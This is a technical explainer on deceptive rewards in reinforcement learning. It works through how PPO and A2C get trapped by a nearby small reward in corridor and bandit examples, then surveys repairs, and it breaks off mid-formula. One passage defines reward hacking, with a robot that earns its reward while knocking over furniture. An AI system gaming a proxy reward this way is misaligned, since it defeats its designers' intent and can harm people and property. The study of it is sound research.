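# Deceptive rewards in reinforcement learning: how agents get trapped and which exploration methods escape

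## What a deceptive reward is, and how PPO and A2C learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For example, a maze might contain an apple worth 1 point, three steps from the start, and a treasure worth 10 points, forty steps away down a different passage. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the agent picks up either one or runs out of time. The points match what the designer intends, since the treasure is the better prize. But an agent that starts by wandering at random will reach the apple many times before it finds the treasure, if it ever does, and each apple makes it slightly more likely to take the route to the apple in the next episode. Before long, the agent walks straight to the apple every time and learns nothing more about the rest of the maze.

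A deceptive reward is correctly specified, but its easily found part draws learning away from the best behaviour. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) built small video games around this idea in *"Superstition" in the Network*. Their definition excludes false information, and their everyday example is sugar, which is pleasant now but a poor long-term diet. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) attributes the problem to agents being able to learn only from experience they gather themselves. How much this matters depends on the learning algorithm, and A2C and PPO, two of the most widely used, are especially vulnerable.

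### States, returns and advantages

The standard vocabulary appears in the paper from which A2C descends, by Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (here, its position in the maze), picks an action $a_t$ (a move) and receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

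$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Whether the maze is deceptive depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the apple, collected on the third move, is worth about 0.98 from the start, and the treasure, collected on the fortieth, is worth about 6.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the apple is worth 0.81 and the treasure only about 0.16, so heading for the apple is the right choice.

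The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state.

Much of the trouble arises because the advantage assumes that the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards. Suppose the agent stands at the fork between the two passages and turns each way half the time. It always finds the apple in one passage, but reaches the treasure in the other only once in a hundred tries. Ignoring the discount, the apple turn is worth 1, the treasure turn is worth 0.1, and the average is 0.55, so the treasure turn has an advantage of −0.45. This calculation is correct, because the apple is the better choice for an agent that cannot yet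 find its way down the treasure passage. The treasure turn becomes the better choice only when the agent succeeds more than one time in ten.

### The policy gradient and A2C

A policy-gradient method treats the policy as a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network, and changes them in the direction that raises expected return. The usual estimate of that direction is

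$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, \hat A_t\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the change in parameters that would make the action taken more likely in that state. The algorithm multiplies this term by the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ and averages over a batch of steps, which makes actions that did better than average more likely and the others less likely.

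A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, trains two functions together. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate of the value $V$. One round of training goes like this:

1. Several copies of the agent act in separate copies of the environment, each for a small number of steps, all under the current policy.
2. For each step the algorithm adds up the next $k$ rewards, adds the critic's discounted estimate for the state reached, and subtracts the critic's estimate for the state it started from. The result is the advantage estimate. With $k = 3$, for example, it is $\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 V(s_{t+3}) - V(s_t)$.
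3. The actor's parameters move along the policy gradient, and the critic's parameters move so as to predict the observed returns better.
4. The algorithm discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

In the original version, A3C, each copy updated the shared parameters independently, whereas A2C waits for all the copies before updating. The parallel copies replace the replay memory used in earlier systems, a store of old experience from which the algorithm keeps relearning. Mnih and colleagues used them to make training more stable and faster, and this worked, but the design leaves A2C with no record of what happened a few updates ago.

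Mnih and colleagues also added an entropy bonus to the objective. Entropy, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, measures how random the policy is in a given state. It is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely (about 1.39 for four actions). The bonus favors more random policies, and the researchers found that it discouraged early convergence to poor deterministic ones.

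The entropy bonus is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that entropy is bounded, so the penalty for driving an action's probability to zero is bounded too. They analyse an alternative, a log barrier, whose penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Random moves also don't ensure that an agent travels widely. An agent can move randomly north and south for a whole episode and cover only three squares. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) documents agents in one game whose policies stayed highly random while the agents kept entirely to squares they had already found safe.

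### PPO

A2C wastes data by using each batch of experience for only one update. However, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) observed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking many update steps on the same batch often changes the policy destructively. Their remedy, PPO, limits how much an algorithm can gain from moving the policy away from the one that collected the data.

A round of PPO begins much like a round of A2C. Parallel copies of the agent gather a batch under the current policy, which becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the algorithm estimates an advantage for every step. It then makes several passes over the batch in small random portions. For each recorded action it computes the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$, which starts at 1 and shows how far that action's probability has moved, and it maximises

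$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action had probability 0.10 before the update. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 doesn't improve the objective further. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. If a good action has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term applies and the gradient pushes the probability back up. Clipping only removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the range, and updates meant for other actions can still push it there. For an action with probability 0.001, the incentive to raise the probability already ends at 0.0012.

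Clipping made training much more stable. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit of any kind. The full PPO objective also subtracts the critic's squared prediction error and can add the same entropy bonus as A2C, though they left the bonus out of those robot tests. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes the clipped objective as the starting point for training language models.

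### Learning only about the places the agent already goes

Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning that they learn only from data gathered by the current policy. The state-visitation distribution makes the consequence exact. It is the share of time that a policy spends in each state, and Agarwal and colleagues write its discounted form, for an agent that starts in $s_0$, as

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid s_0).$$

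Early steps count for more than late ones, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Now give the policy one adjustable number $\theta_{s,a}$ for each action in each state, turned into probabilities by the usual softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total). The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d^\pi(s)\;\pi(a|s)\;A^\pi(s,a).$$

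The three factors multiply. A junction deep in the treasure passage may have an action with a huge advantage, but if the agent almost never gets there, $d^\pi(s)$ is close to zero and so is the gradient. The same happens if the agent gets there but almost never takes the good action, because $\pi(a|s)$ is then close to zero. In effect, each state has its own learning rate, which depends on the agent's current policy.

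Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best policy if it has exact gradients, a small enough step size and a starting distribution that gives every state some probability. The maze shows why the last condition matters. If some episodes begin inside the treasure passage, the agent learns its way down the passage without having to turn into it. Once it succeeds more than one time in ten, the advantage of the treasure turn becomes positive and the agent learns to take it. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the method converges when every episode starts at the same door, as in ordinary training.

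*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) isolates the same feedback loop in a very small problem. The agent sees one of several contexts and earns a reward of 1 for picking the action that matches it, and 0 otherwise. If $u$ is the agent's success rate in a context, the on-policy gradient there is proportional to $u(1-u)$. Under supervised learning, where the program sees the right answer each time, the corresponding factor is $1-u$. At a success rate of 1%, these factors are 0.0099 and 0.99, so the agent that must find the answer itself gets a hundredth of the learning signal. When the contexts also shared parameters, and so interfered with one another, a fifth of on-policy runs went through a plateau where improvement almost stopped. The plateaus disappeared when the agent chose its actions uniformly at random during training. They also disappeared under supervised learning,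 so interference alone did not cause them.

### Deceptive, sparse and misspecified rewards

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine to distinguish three problems people often confuse. If the robot earns a reward only on arrival, the reward is sparse. It is zero almost everywhere, so the robot may need a long run of correct moves before it gets any signal. The paper also tested PPO on a simulated arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf, and PPO never found a reward in a billion frames of training. If a designer instead rewards the robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the machine, the robot gets a signal at every step, but the reward is deceptive because the signal may lead into a dead end. The third problem is reward hacking, in which the robot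 earns its reward but knocks over furniture or drives through a wall on the way.

There is no sharp line between sparse and deceptive rewards. Without the apple, the maze's reward is merely sparse, and the agent wanders without direction but has no habit to unlearn. Adding the apple gives the agent an early reward signal, which stops it from exploring further.

The line between deception and reward hacking is sharper, because it depends on whether the reward is correct. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare the true reward function with an imperfect proxy on which the agent trains. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy return can never decrease the expected true return. They show that this almost never holds, because over all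 stochastic policies it requires one of the two functions to be constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical threshold, under which a policy trained on the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than some baseline policy, such as typical human driving.

An agent trapped by a deceptive reward does badly on the same reward function it trains on. The agent with the apple, for example, scores 1 when it could have scored 10. A reward hacker scores well on the function it trains on but fails by the designer's measure. The coffee robot could be an example of either problem. Its distance reward is deceptive if going around the obstacle still earns the highest total. If sitting in the dead end earns the most, the designer wrote the wrong reward, and better exploration would only help the robot find the dead end sooner.

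### Three meanings of "stuck"

*Reward Inflation* (2026) uses a convenient test for a trapped agent. On an 8-by-8 grid of slippery ice, a goal at least five moves from the start gives a reward of 0.25, and another at least fourteen moves away gives a reward of 1. A run counts as trapped if the final policy reaches the smaller reward more often than the larger one over 1,000 trial episodes. The learner is Q-learning, which estimates action values and replays old experience, so policy-gradient methods are not the only ones that can get trapped. The test does not identify the cause, and a score can settle at the value of the smaller reward for quite different reasons.

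The agent may be at a true local optimum of the return, where no small change improves its policy although a better policy exists. The apple habit is a local optimum as long as the agent performs very badly in the far passage, since turning that way slightly more often loses apples and gains almost nothing. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives a clearer example with two states, left and right. Staying left carries a penalty of 1 per period, staying right carries none, and crossing carries a penalty of 2. The best plan for a patient agent is to go right and stay there. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the probability $\theta$ of choosing "right" in either state. The long-run penalty per period is then $(1-\theta)(1+3\theta)$, which rises from 1 at $\theta = 0$ to 4/3 at $\theta = 1/3$, then falls to 0 at $\theta = 1$. An agent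 that starts well below one third slides back to always choosing left, even with perfect gradients. This happens because the two states share a parameter, as states often do in neural networks. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) proves that the policy gradient can similarly settle on the worse of two joint habits when two cooperating agents choose independently. More training does not help in any of these cases, so the agent needs a large change of policy or a different objective.

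A very small gradient can look like a local optimum. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the far end, where the policy picks the correct action less than a quarter of the time in each state. For long chains, the size of the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. With $H = 1000$ that is below $10^{-119}$, while the policy's value is at least 125 below the best possible. An uphill direction exists, but no computer could follow it in practice. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a milder example, in which a badly initialised policy in a one-state problem stayed near a poor choice for about 8 million iterations before leaving it, so a run stopped at 5 million would have appeared to be stuck at a local optimum.

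Both of those descriptions concern the exact gradient, but in practice an algorithm has to estimate the gradient from a batch of episodes. If none of them reached the treasure, the estimate contains no information about it, however good the true gradient is. The agent may never have found the treasure, or it may have found it and forgotten it. A lucky episode affects only one update in A2C, or a few passes over one batch in PPO, before the algorithm discards the data. *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds that each later update alters all the network's parameters, so a long run of apple episodes can overwrite what the rare treasure episode changed. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that when an update rule commits too quickly to whatever it samples, there is a positive probability that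 one inferior action comes up so many times in a row that the agent never tries the others again. A log of past episodes can show whether the agent forgot the treasure or never found it. If an early episode scored 10 and no later one did, the agent has already reached the treasure, and a memory of the route could help it return.

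## A corridor and a three-armed bandit: the trap worked out by hand

A memory of good episodes can't help every trapped agent. In some problems, a learner moves towards the smaller reward even when it follows the exact gradient, so neither unlucky samples nor forgetting can explain the failure. Two of these problems are small enough to solve by hand. The first is a corridor, where the distance between the rewards causes the trap. The second is a choice among three actions, which involves no distance, and there the softmax causes the trap.

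### The corridor

The agent starts in a corridor, two steps from a reward of 1 on its left and eighteen steps from a reward of 10 on its right. Reaching either reward ends the episode, and every step, including the last, multiplies the reward by a discount factor of 0.95. The policy has a single parameter $p$, the probability of stepping right, which is the same on every square. An agent that always goes left earns $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, and one that always goes right earns $10 \times 0.95^{18} \approx 3.97$, more than four times as much.

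To find the return for other values of $p$, number the squares from 0 (the small reward) to 20 (the large one), so that the agent starts on square 2. Let $V(x)$ be the expected discounted reward from square $x$. Then

$$V(x) = 0.95\,\big[p\,V(x+1) + (1-p)\,V(x-1)\big], \qquad V(0)=1,\quad V(20)=10.$$

Trying $V(x) = \lambda^x$ turns this into a quadratic equation with two roots,

$$\lambda_\pm = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4(0.95)^2\,p(1-p)}}{2(0.95)\,p},$$

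and mixing the two solutions so that they fit both ends of the corridor gives the return from the start:

$$J(p) = V(2) = \frac{\lambda_+^{20}\lambda_-^{2} - \lambda_-^{20}\lambda_+^{2} + 10\,(\lambda_+^{2} - \lambda_-^{2})}{\lambda_+^{20} - \lambda_-^{20}}.$$

The term with the factor 10 is the contribution of the large reward, and the rest comes from the small one. Rounded values are:

| $p$ | From the small reward | From the large reward | $J(p)$ |
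|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

The return falls to a minimum of about 0.515 near $p = 0.54$, then rises. An agent that starts by moving at random has $p = 0.5$, just below that minimum. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.51 reduces its expected return from the small reward by about 0.021 and increases its expected return from the large one by only about 0.009. The exact gradient therefore points toward smaller $p$, and following it in small steps leads to $p = 0$ and a return of 0.90. The agent would have to step right about two-thirds of the time to match that return.

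At $p = 0.5$ the agent reaches the large reward in one episode out of ten, but those successful walks take 132 steps on average, and discounting leaves about 2% of the reward's value. Without discounting, the return would be 1 plus 9 times the chance of reaching the right-hand end. That chance rises with $p$ everywhere, so the local optimum would disappear, though for small $p$ the slope would be too slight to follow in practice.

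The single parameter also matters. At $p = 0.5$, stepping right is already the better move from the fifth square right of the start onwards. But the gradient for $p$ sums the contributions of all the squares, weighted by how often the agent visits them, and the squares near the start dominate. With a separate parameter for each square, the agent could learn to go right deep in the corridor, but it would also be learning to go left at the start, so it would visit the deeper squares less and less.

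A recent model of animal foraging has a reward curve with a similar shape. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) places a forager on a line with a reward of 1 at its starting point and a larger reward $R$ at a distance $d$. The forager can stay where it is and collect the reward at every step. With probability $\varepsilon$ it moves at random, and otherwise it heads for the best reward it has found. Except in extreme cases, its expected reward has one local maximum at $\varepsilon = 0$ and another at an intermediate value of $\varepsilon$. Never exploring is best when $R = 2.5$ and $d = 10$, but some exploration is best if $R$ rises to 5 or $d$ falls to 5.

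The local maximum at zero exists because, for a distance $d$ of two or more and a small enough $\varepsilon$, the forager loses more reward by exploring than it gains. The loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$, because each step away from home immediately reduces its reward. It gains only if it takes $d$ outward steps almost in a row, which has a probability of order $\varepsilon^d$. A forager that began with little exploration and adjusted its rate by small amounts would therefore end up not exploring at all, even where a higher rate would earn more reward.

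The learner in this model estimates values instead of following a policy gradient. Its exploration rate stays fixed, so it keeps exploring even after it has found the large reward. Its return therefore has its second maximum at an intermediate exploration rate, whereas the corridor's return keeps rising up to $p = 1$.

### Three arms and a softmax

A bandit is a reinforcement-learning problem with a single state. The agent picks an action (an "arm", as on a slot machine), receives a reward and picks again. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* uses a bandit with three arms, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy is again a softmax, $\pi_a = e^{\theta_a}/\sum_i e^{\theta_i}$, with one adjustable number $\theta_a$, called a logit, for each arm. The expected reward is $J = \sum_i \pi_i r_i$.

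Raising $\theta_a$ a little increases $\pi_a$ at the rate $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ and decreases every other $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i\pi_a$. Adding up the effects on $J$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi_a r_a - \pi_a\sum_i \pi_i r_i = \pi_a\,(r_a - J).$$

This is the earlier gradient formula with only one state, so each logit moves at a rate equal to the arm's probability times its advantage. A policy that mostly picks the worst arm, with probabilities (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), has an expected reward of 0.149. One that has nearly settled on the second-best arm, with probabilities (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), has an expected reward of 0.893.

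| Arm | Advantage at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) | Update | Advantage at (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pays 1.0 | 0.851 | 0.0085 | 0.107 | 0.0011 |
| pays 0.9 | 0.751 | 0.0376 | 0.007 | 0.0069 |
| pays 0.1 | −0.049 | −0.0461 | −0.793 | −0.0079 |

In the first case, the logit of the 0.9 arm rises more than four times as fast as that of the best arm. In the second case, the 0.9 arm's logit rises more than six times as fast, even though the best arm's advantage is fifteen times larger. The best arm's probability falls in the second case even though its logit rises, because a softmax probability depends on how a logit compares with the others.

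The 0.1 arm causes most of this. The 0.9 arm's update of 0.0069 is the sum of 0.0001 from draws of the 0.9 arm itself, −0.0010 from draws of the 1.0 arm, and 0.0078 from draws of the 0.1 arm. When the algorithm makes a bad arm less likely, most of the freed probability goes to whichever arm is already most likely. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, therefore call arms worse than the current favourite "harmful" and better ones "allies". With only the 1.0 and 0.9 arms, the 1.0 arm's logit would always rise faster than the 0.9 arm's.

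To see when the best arm gains on the second, subtract one update from the other and rearrange. The best arm's logit rises faster if

$$2(r_1 - r_2)\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_3} + (r_1 - r_3)\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} > r_2 - r_3.$$

For these rewards the right-hand side is 0.8. The left-hand side is 0.18 at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) and 0.21 at (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), so the best arm loses ground at both. Once the policy has nearly settled on the second arm, $\pi_1/\pi_2$ is close to zero, and the condition becomes

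$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_3} > \frac{r_2 - r_3}{2(r_1 - r_2)} = 4.$$

The policies that fail this test make up the "bad region". To leave it, the agent must pick the best arm more than four times as often as the worst. If the second arm gave a reward of 0.99 instead of 0.9, that ratio would have to exceed 44.5. The bad region is therefore larger when the second arm is nearly as good as the best one.

The agent eventually escapes. The 0.1 arm's logit keeps falling until the arm is too rare to hold the average reward below 0.9, and the 0.9 arm's logit then starts to fall too. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, escaping took more than 7,000 iterations from a starting policy of (0.01, 0.05, 0.94). When the first two probabilities were swapped, to (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy came close to the optimum within 100 iterations.

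Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, call this effect the softmax gravity well. They ran twenty trials with six arms, random rewards and random starting policies. Some runs found the best arm quickly, while others stayed near a worse one and took many orders of magnitude longer. They also proved that some starting policies need at least $C/(\Delta\,\pi_1)$ steps to escape, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best rewards, $\pi_1$ is the best arm's initial probability and $C$ is a constant. Neither larger steps nor normalised gradients solved the problem well.

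### From slow to exponentially slow

A wait of 7,000 iterations is tolerable, but Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) show in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that such waits can multiply when decisions depend on one another. They built an environment around a chain of key states. In each one, the agent can stop for an immediate reward of about one half or move along the chain for no immediate reward. Moving on is the best choice in every key state, but it is worth nearly 1 only if the agent also moves on in the states that follow. A third action gives a slightly smaller reward than stopping and has a small chance of carrying the agent further along.

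Learning has to begin at the end of the chain. Until the agent has learned to move on two states further along, the gradient makes moving on less likely in the current state. By the time the gradient reverses, the right action has become so rare that its logit hardly moves. Li and colleagues prove that each state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places further along. Ignoring constants, if one state took 1,000 updates, the next ones in this sequence would take about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. In total, the method needs at least

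$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

iterations to come within 0.07 of the best possible value on average, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The discount factor $\gamma$ appears in an exponent of an exponent, so more patient agents face far longer waits.

This result assumes exact gradients, a policy that starts out choosing all actions with equal probability, and episodes that are equally likely to start in any state. Even under these conditions, the guarantee that Agarwal and colleagues proved holds only in the very long run. But the chain is a worst case built for the proof, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary tasks resemble it.

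Experiments on simpler chains suggest that the problem also arises outside the proof. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested agents on a line where they could jump off at any point for an immediate reward or walk to the end for a better one. At the start, jumping off was worth 80% as much as walking the whole way. Softmax policy gradient was much slower to learn the full walk than updates that push directly towards the action with the highest estimated value. When they added a third action that ended the episode with no reward, which has the same role as the 0.1 arm, softmax policy gradient became very slow even with seven states.

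Laroche and Tachet des Combes identify a second cause of delay, which is that policy gradients are slow to unlearn. If an agent makes $n$ updates towards one action and the values then reverse, it needs at least $n$ more updates to get back to where it began. If the step size shrinks with the square root of time, it needs nearly $3n$. In an idealised chain where each decision must reverse before the one preceding it can, the total is at least $2^{|\mathcal{S}|-1}$ steps, though they acknowledge that this thought experiment overstates the problem.

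### How PPO's clipping adds a trap

Li and colleagues see their result as favouring PPO, which they class with natural policy gradients. Those methods rescale the update so that an arm's probability no longer limits how fast its logit changes, and they need only a polynomial number of iterations. But PPO's clipping makes updates depend on probability again, in a different way, because it limits each change to a fraction of the action's current probability.

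Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, work through an example with three arms that pay 1, 0.5 and −50. The agent starts with probabilities (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the clipping limit is 20%. In their simplified version of PPO, the agent draws one arm at a time. If the reward is positive, that arm's probability rises by the full 20% and the other two lose equal shares. If the reward is negative, it falls by 20% and the other two gain equal shares. There are three possible first draws:

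- The agent draws the best arm with probability 0.2, and the arm's probability rises to 0.24.
- It draws the second arm with probability 0.6. That arm rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and the best arm drops to 0.14.
- It draws the worst arm with probability 0.2. That arm falls to 0.16, and the best arm rises to 0.22.

After one update, the best arm's probability is on average $0.2(0.24) + 0.6(0.14) + 0.2(0.22) = 0.176$. The expected distance from the optimal policy, which is 1 minus this probability, grows from 0.8 to 0.824 after that update and to about 0.999 after six. The best arm's reward is twice the second arm's, but this makes no difference because the calculation uses only the sign of the reward. The second arm's probability can rise by 0.12 in one update, while the best arm's can rise by only 0.04.

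Wang and colleagues then ran PPO on this bandit for 1,000 iterations, starting from random policies. About 30% of the trials ended up trapped at the second arm, and 20% got trapped in a version with a continuous range of actions. Ordinary policy gradient found the best arm, so they attribute the trapping to PPO's clipping. They used only ten random seeds, so these percentages represent three runs and two runs, which are better evidence that the effect exists than of how often it occurs. The same asymmetry between common and rare actions matters when language models are trained with clipped objectives.

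Their fix, TRGPPO, varies the clipping range from action to action. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action distributions, then calculates how much each action's probability can change within that limit. The probabilities of rare actions can grow by a much larger factor. For example, a limit that lets a probability of 0.5 grow by a factor of 1.2 lets a probability of 0.01 grow by a factor of about 4.5.

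TRGPPO found the best arm in almost every bandit trial. It also earned more reward than PPO on five of six simulated robot tasks, though often by a small margin (7,075 against 6,621 on the humanoid task, for example). Raising the clipping limit to 60% for every action failed on most of the tasks, so the limit has to be raised for rare actions in particular. However, these robot tasks don't contain a tempting small reward, so they test stability better than escape. A wider clipping range also has no effect on an action until the agent tries it.

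### Sampling noise and the baseline

The hand calculation for PPO uses the raw reward in place of the advantage, so every draw of the 0.5 arm makes that arm more likely. This would change if the algorithm subtracted a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward before updating. Once the agent almost never draws the −50 arm, the average reward lies between 0.5 and 1. For example, it is 0.55 if the agent draws the arm that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and the 0.5 arm with probability 0.9. The 0.5 arm then has a negative advantage, so drawing it makes it less likely. Part of the trap in this example therefore comes from the missing baseline.

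The first bandit shows what the baseline does when the gradient comes from samples. Suppose the agent draws arm $a$, and let $b$ be the baseline. The update raises $\theta_a$ by $(r_a - b)(1-\pi_a)$ and lowers every other $\theta_i$ by $(r_a - b)\,\pi_i$, all multiplied by the step size. The average over many draws is the same for any fixed $b$, but individual draws differ a great deal. At (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), there are three instructive cases:

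- With $b = 0$, every draw of the 0.9 arm lowers the best arm's logit by 0.009, and each rare draw of the best arm raises it by 0.99. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving the average of 0.0011 found earlier. But there is a 37% chance that the best arm doesn't come up in 100 draws even if its probability stays at 1%, and throughout such a run its logit only falls.
- With $b = 0.893$, the current average, a draw of the 0.9 arm lowers the best arm's logit by only 0.00007. An unlucky run does little damage.
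- With $b = 1$, a draw of the 0.9 arm raises the best arm's logit by 0.001, because 0.9 is now a disappointment. The habit weakens itself.

A2C and PPO use the critic's estimate as the baseline, so they are in the second case once the critic is accurate. This keeps bad luck from pushing the agent further into the trap. But once the agent has settled on a reward of 0.9, the critic also predicts 0.9, so an ordinary episode barely changes the policy.

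### Repairs and their limits

Most proposed repairs try to remove the softmax's bias towards actions that are already common. Such a repair can succeed on the bandit but fail in the corridor, where the problem is that the return itself slopes the wrong way.

**Entropy regularization** adds the entropy bonus described earlier, here with weight $\tau$. On a bandit, the best policy under the new objective is proportional to $e^{r_a/\tau}$, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that policy gradient converges to it exponentially fast. But $\tau$ is hard to choose. With $\tau = 0.1$, the best arm's logit rises at (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and the second arm's falls, but the final policy still picks the 0.9 arm 27% of the time. With $\tau = 0.02$, the final policy picks the best arm 99% of the time, but at (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) the second arm's logit still rises more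 than twice as fast as the best arm's. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) notes that exploration bonuses have the same drawback, because they also change the objective and so can change which policy is optimal.

One way around this is to train with the entropy term first and then switch it off. On a bandit this removes the dependence on the starting policy, but the right time to switch depends on the gap between the two best rewards, which the agent doesn't know. The log barrier mentioned in the previous section is guaranteed to converge in a polynomial number of iterations, though *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) notes that practitioners use it less than entropy. Neither entropy nor the log barrier is enough in the corridor, because both pull $p$ towards 0.5, where their gradients are zero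 and the gradient of the return still favours moving left.

**Natural gradients** remove the factor $\pi_a$ from the update, so each logit moves in proportion to its advantage. The best arm's probability then rises relative to the second-best arm's at every step, whatever the policy. With exact advantages and a step size of 0.4, a policy starting at (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) would pick these two arms equally often after about 115 iterations. But when the agent estimates the advantages from a few samples, these fast updates can commit it too soon to an inferior arm, as described earlier. In the corridor, where the policy has one parameter, the natural gradient changes only the length of the step, so the agent still goes left.

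**Escort policy gradient**, which Mei and colleagues proposed along with their account of the gravity well, replaces the softmax with $\pi_a = |\theta_a|^k/\sum_i|\theta_i|^k$. The factor $\pi_a$ in the gradient becomes $\pi_a^{1-1/k}$, which is larger than $\pi_a$ for rare actions. With $k = 2$, the relative growth of each parameter depends only on the arm's advantage, much as with natural gradients. They tested it with exact gradients on a four-room maze with one goal worth 1.0 and four lesser goals worth 0.7. The lesser goals often left the softmax agent stuck on plateaus, while the escort agent quickly reached the best goal. The escort agent also did better on a digit-classification task with sampled gradients. Laroche and Tachet des Combes found that the method became unstable when parameters crossed zero, which limited the usable step sizes. On their chain without the useless third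 action, it was about as slow as the softmax because it unlearns no faster.

### Delightful Policy Gradient

A newer proposal keeps the softmax and changes how much each sample counts. Ian Osband introduced it in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026). The surprisal of an action is $-\log\pi_a$, which is large when the action is unlikely, and its "delight" is its advantage times its surprisal. The method multiplies each term of the policy gradient by a weight between 0 and 1,

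$$w_a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{delight}/\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ is now a temperature, usually set to 1. A rare action that turns out well gets a weight above one half, a rare action that turns out badly gets a weight near zero, and a common action gets about one half.

At (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) the three weights are 0.62, 0.50 and 0.03. Draws of the 0.1 arm, which caused the 0.9 arm's growth, now have almost no influence. The best arm's logit rises by 0.0006, while the second arm's falls by 0.0004. The method no longer follows the true gradient of the expected reward, and *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes it as deliberately biased.

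Mei and Osband prove that this removes the trap for bandits, and for larger problems in which every state has its own parameters and the agent keeps reaching every state. Their bound on the escape time is for the limit of zero temperature, where the method ignores every action with a negative advantage. Near a policy that has settled on a worse arm $j$, and provided the best arm still has a fair share of the remaining probability, the time to leave the neighbourhood or to bring the best arm level with $j$ is at most

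$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,(1-\pi_j)}\,\log\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_1},$$

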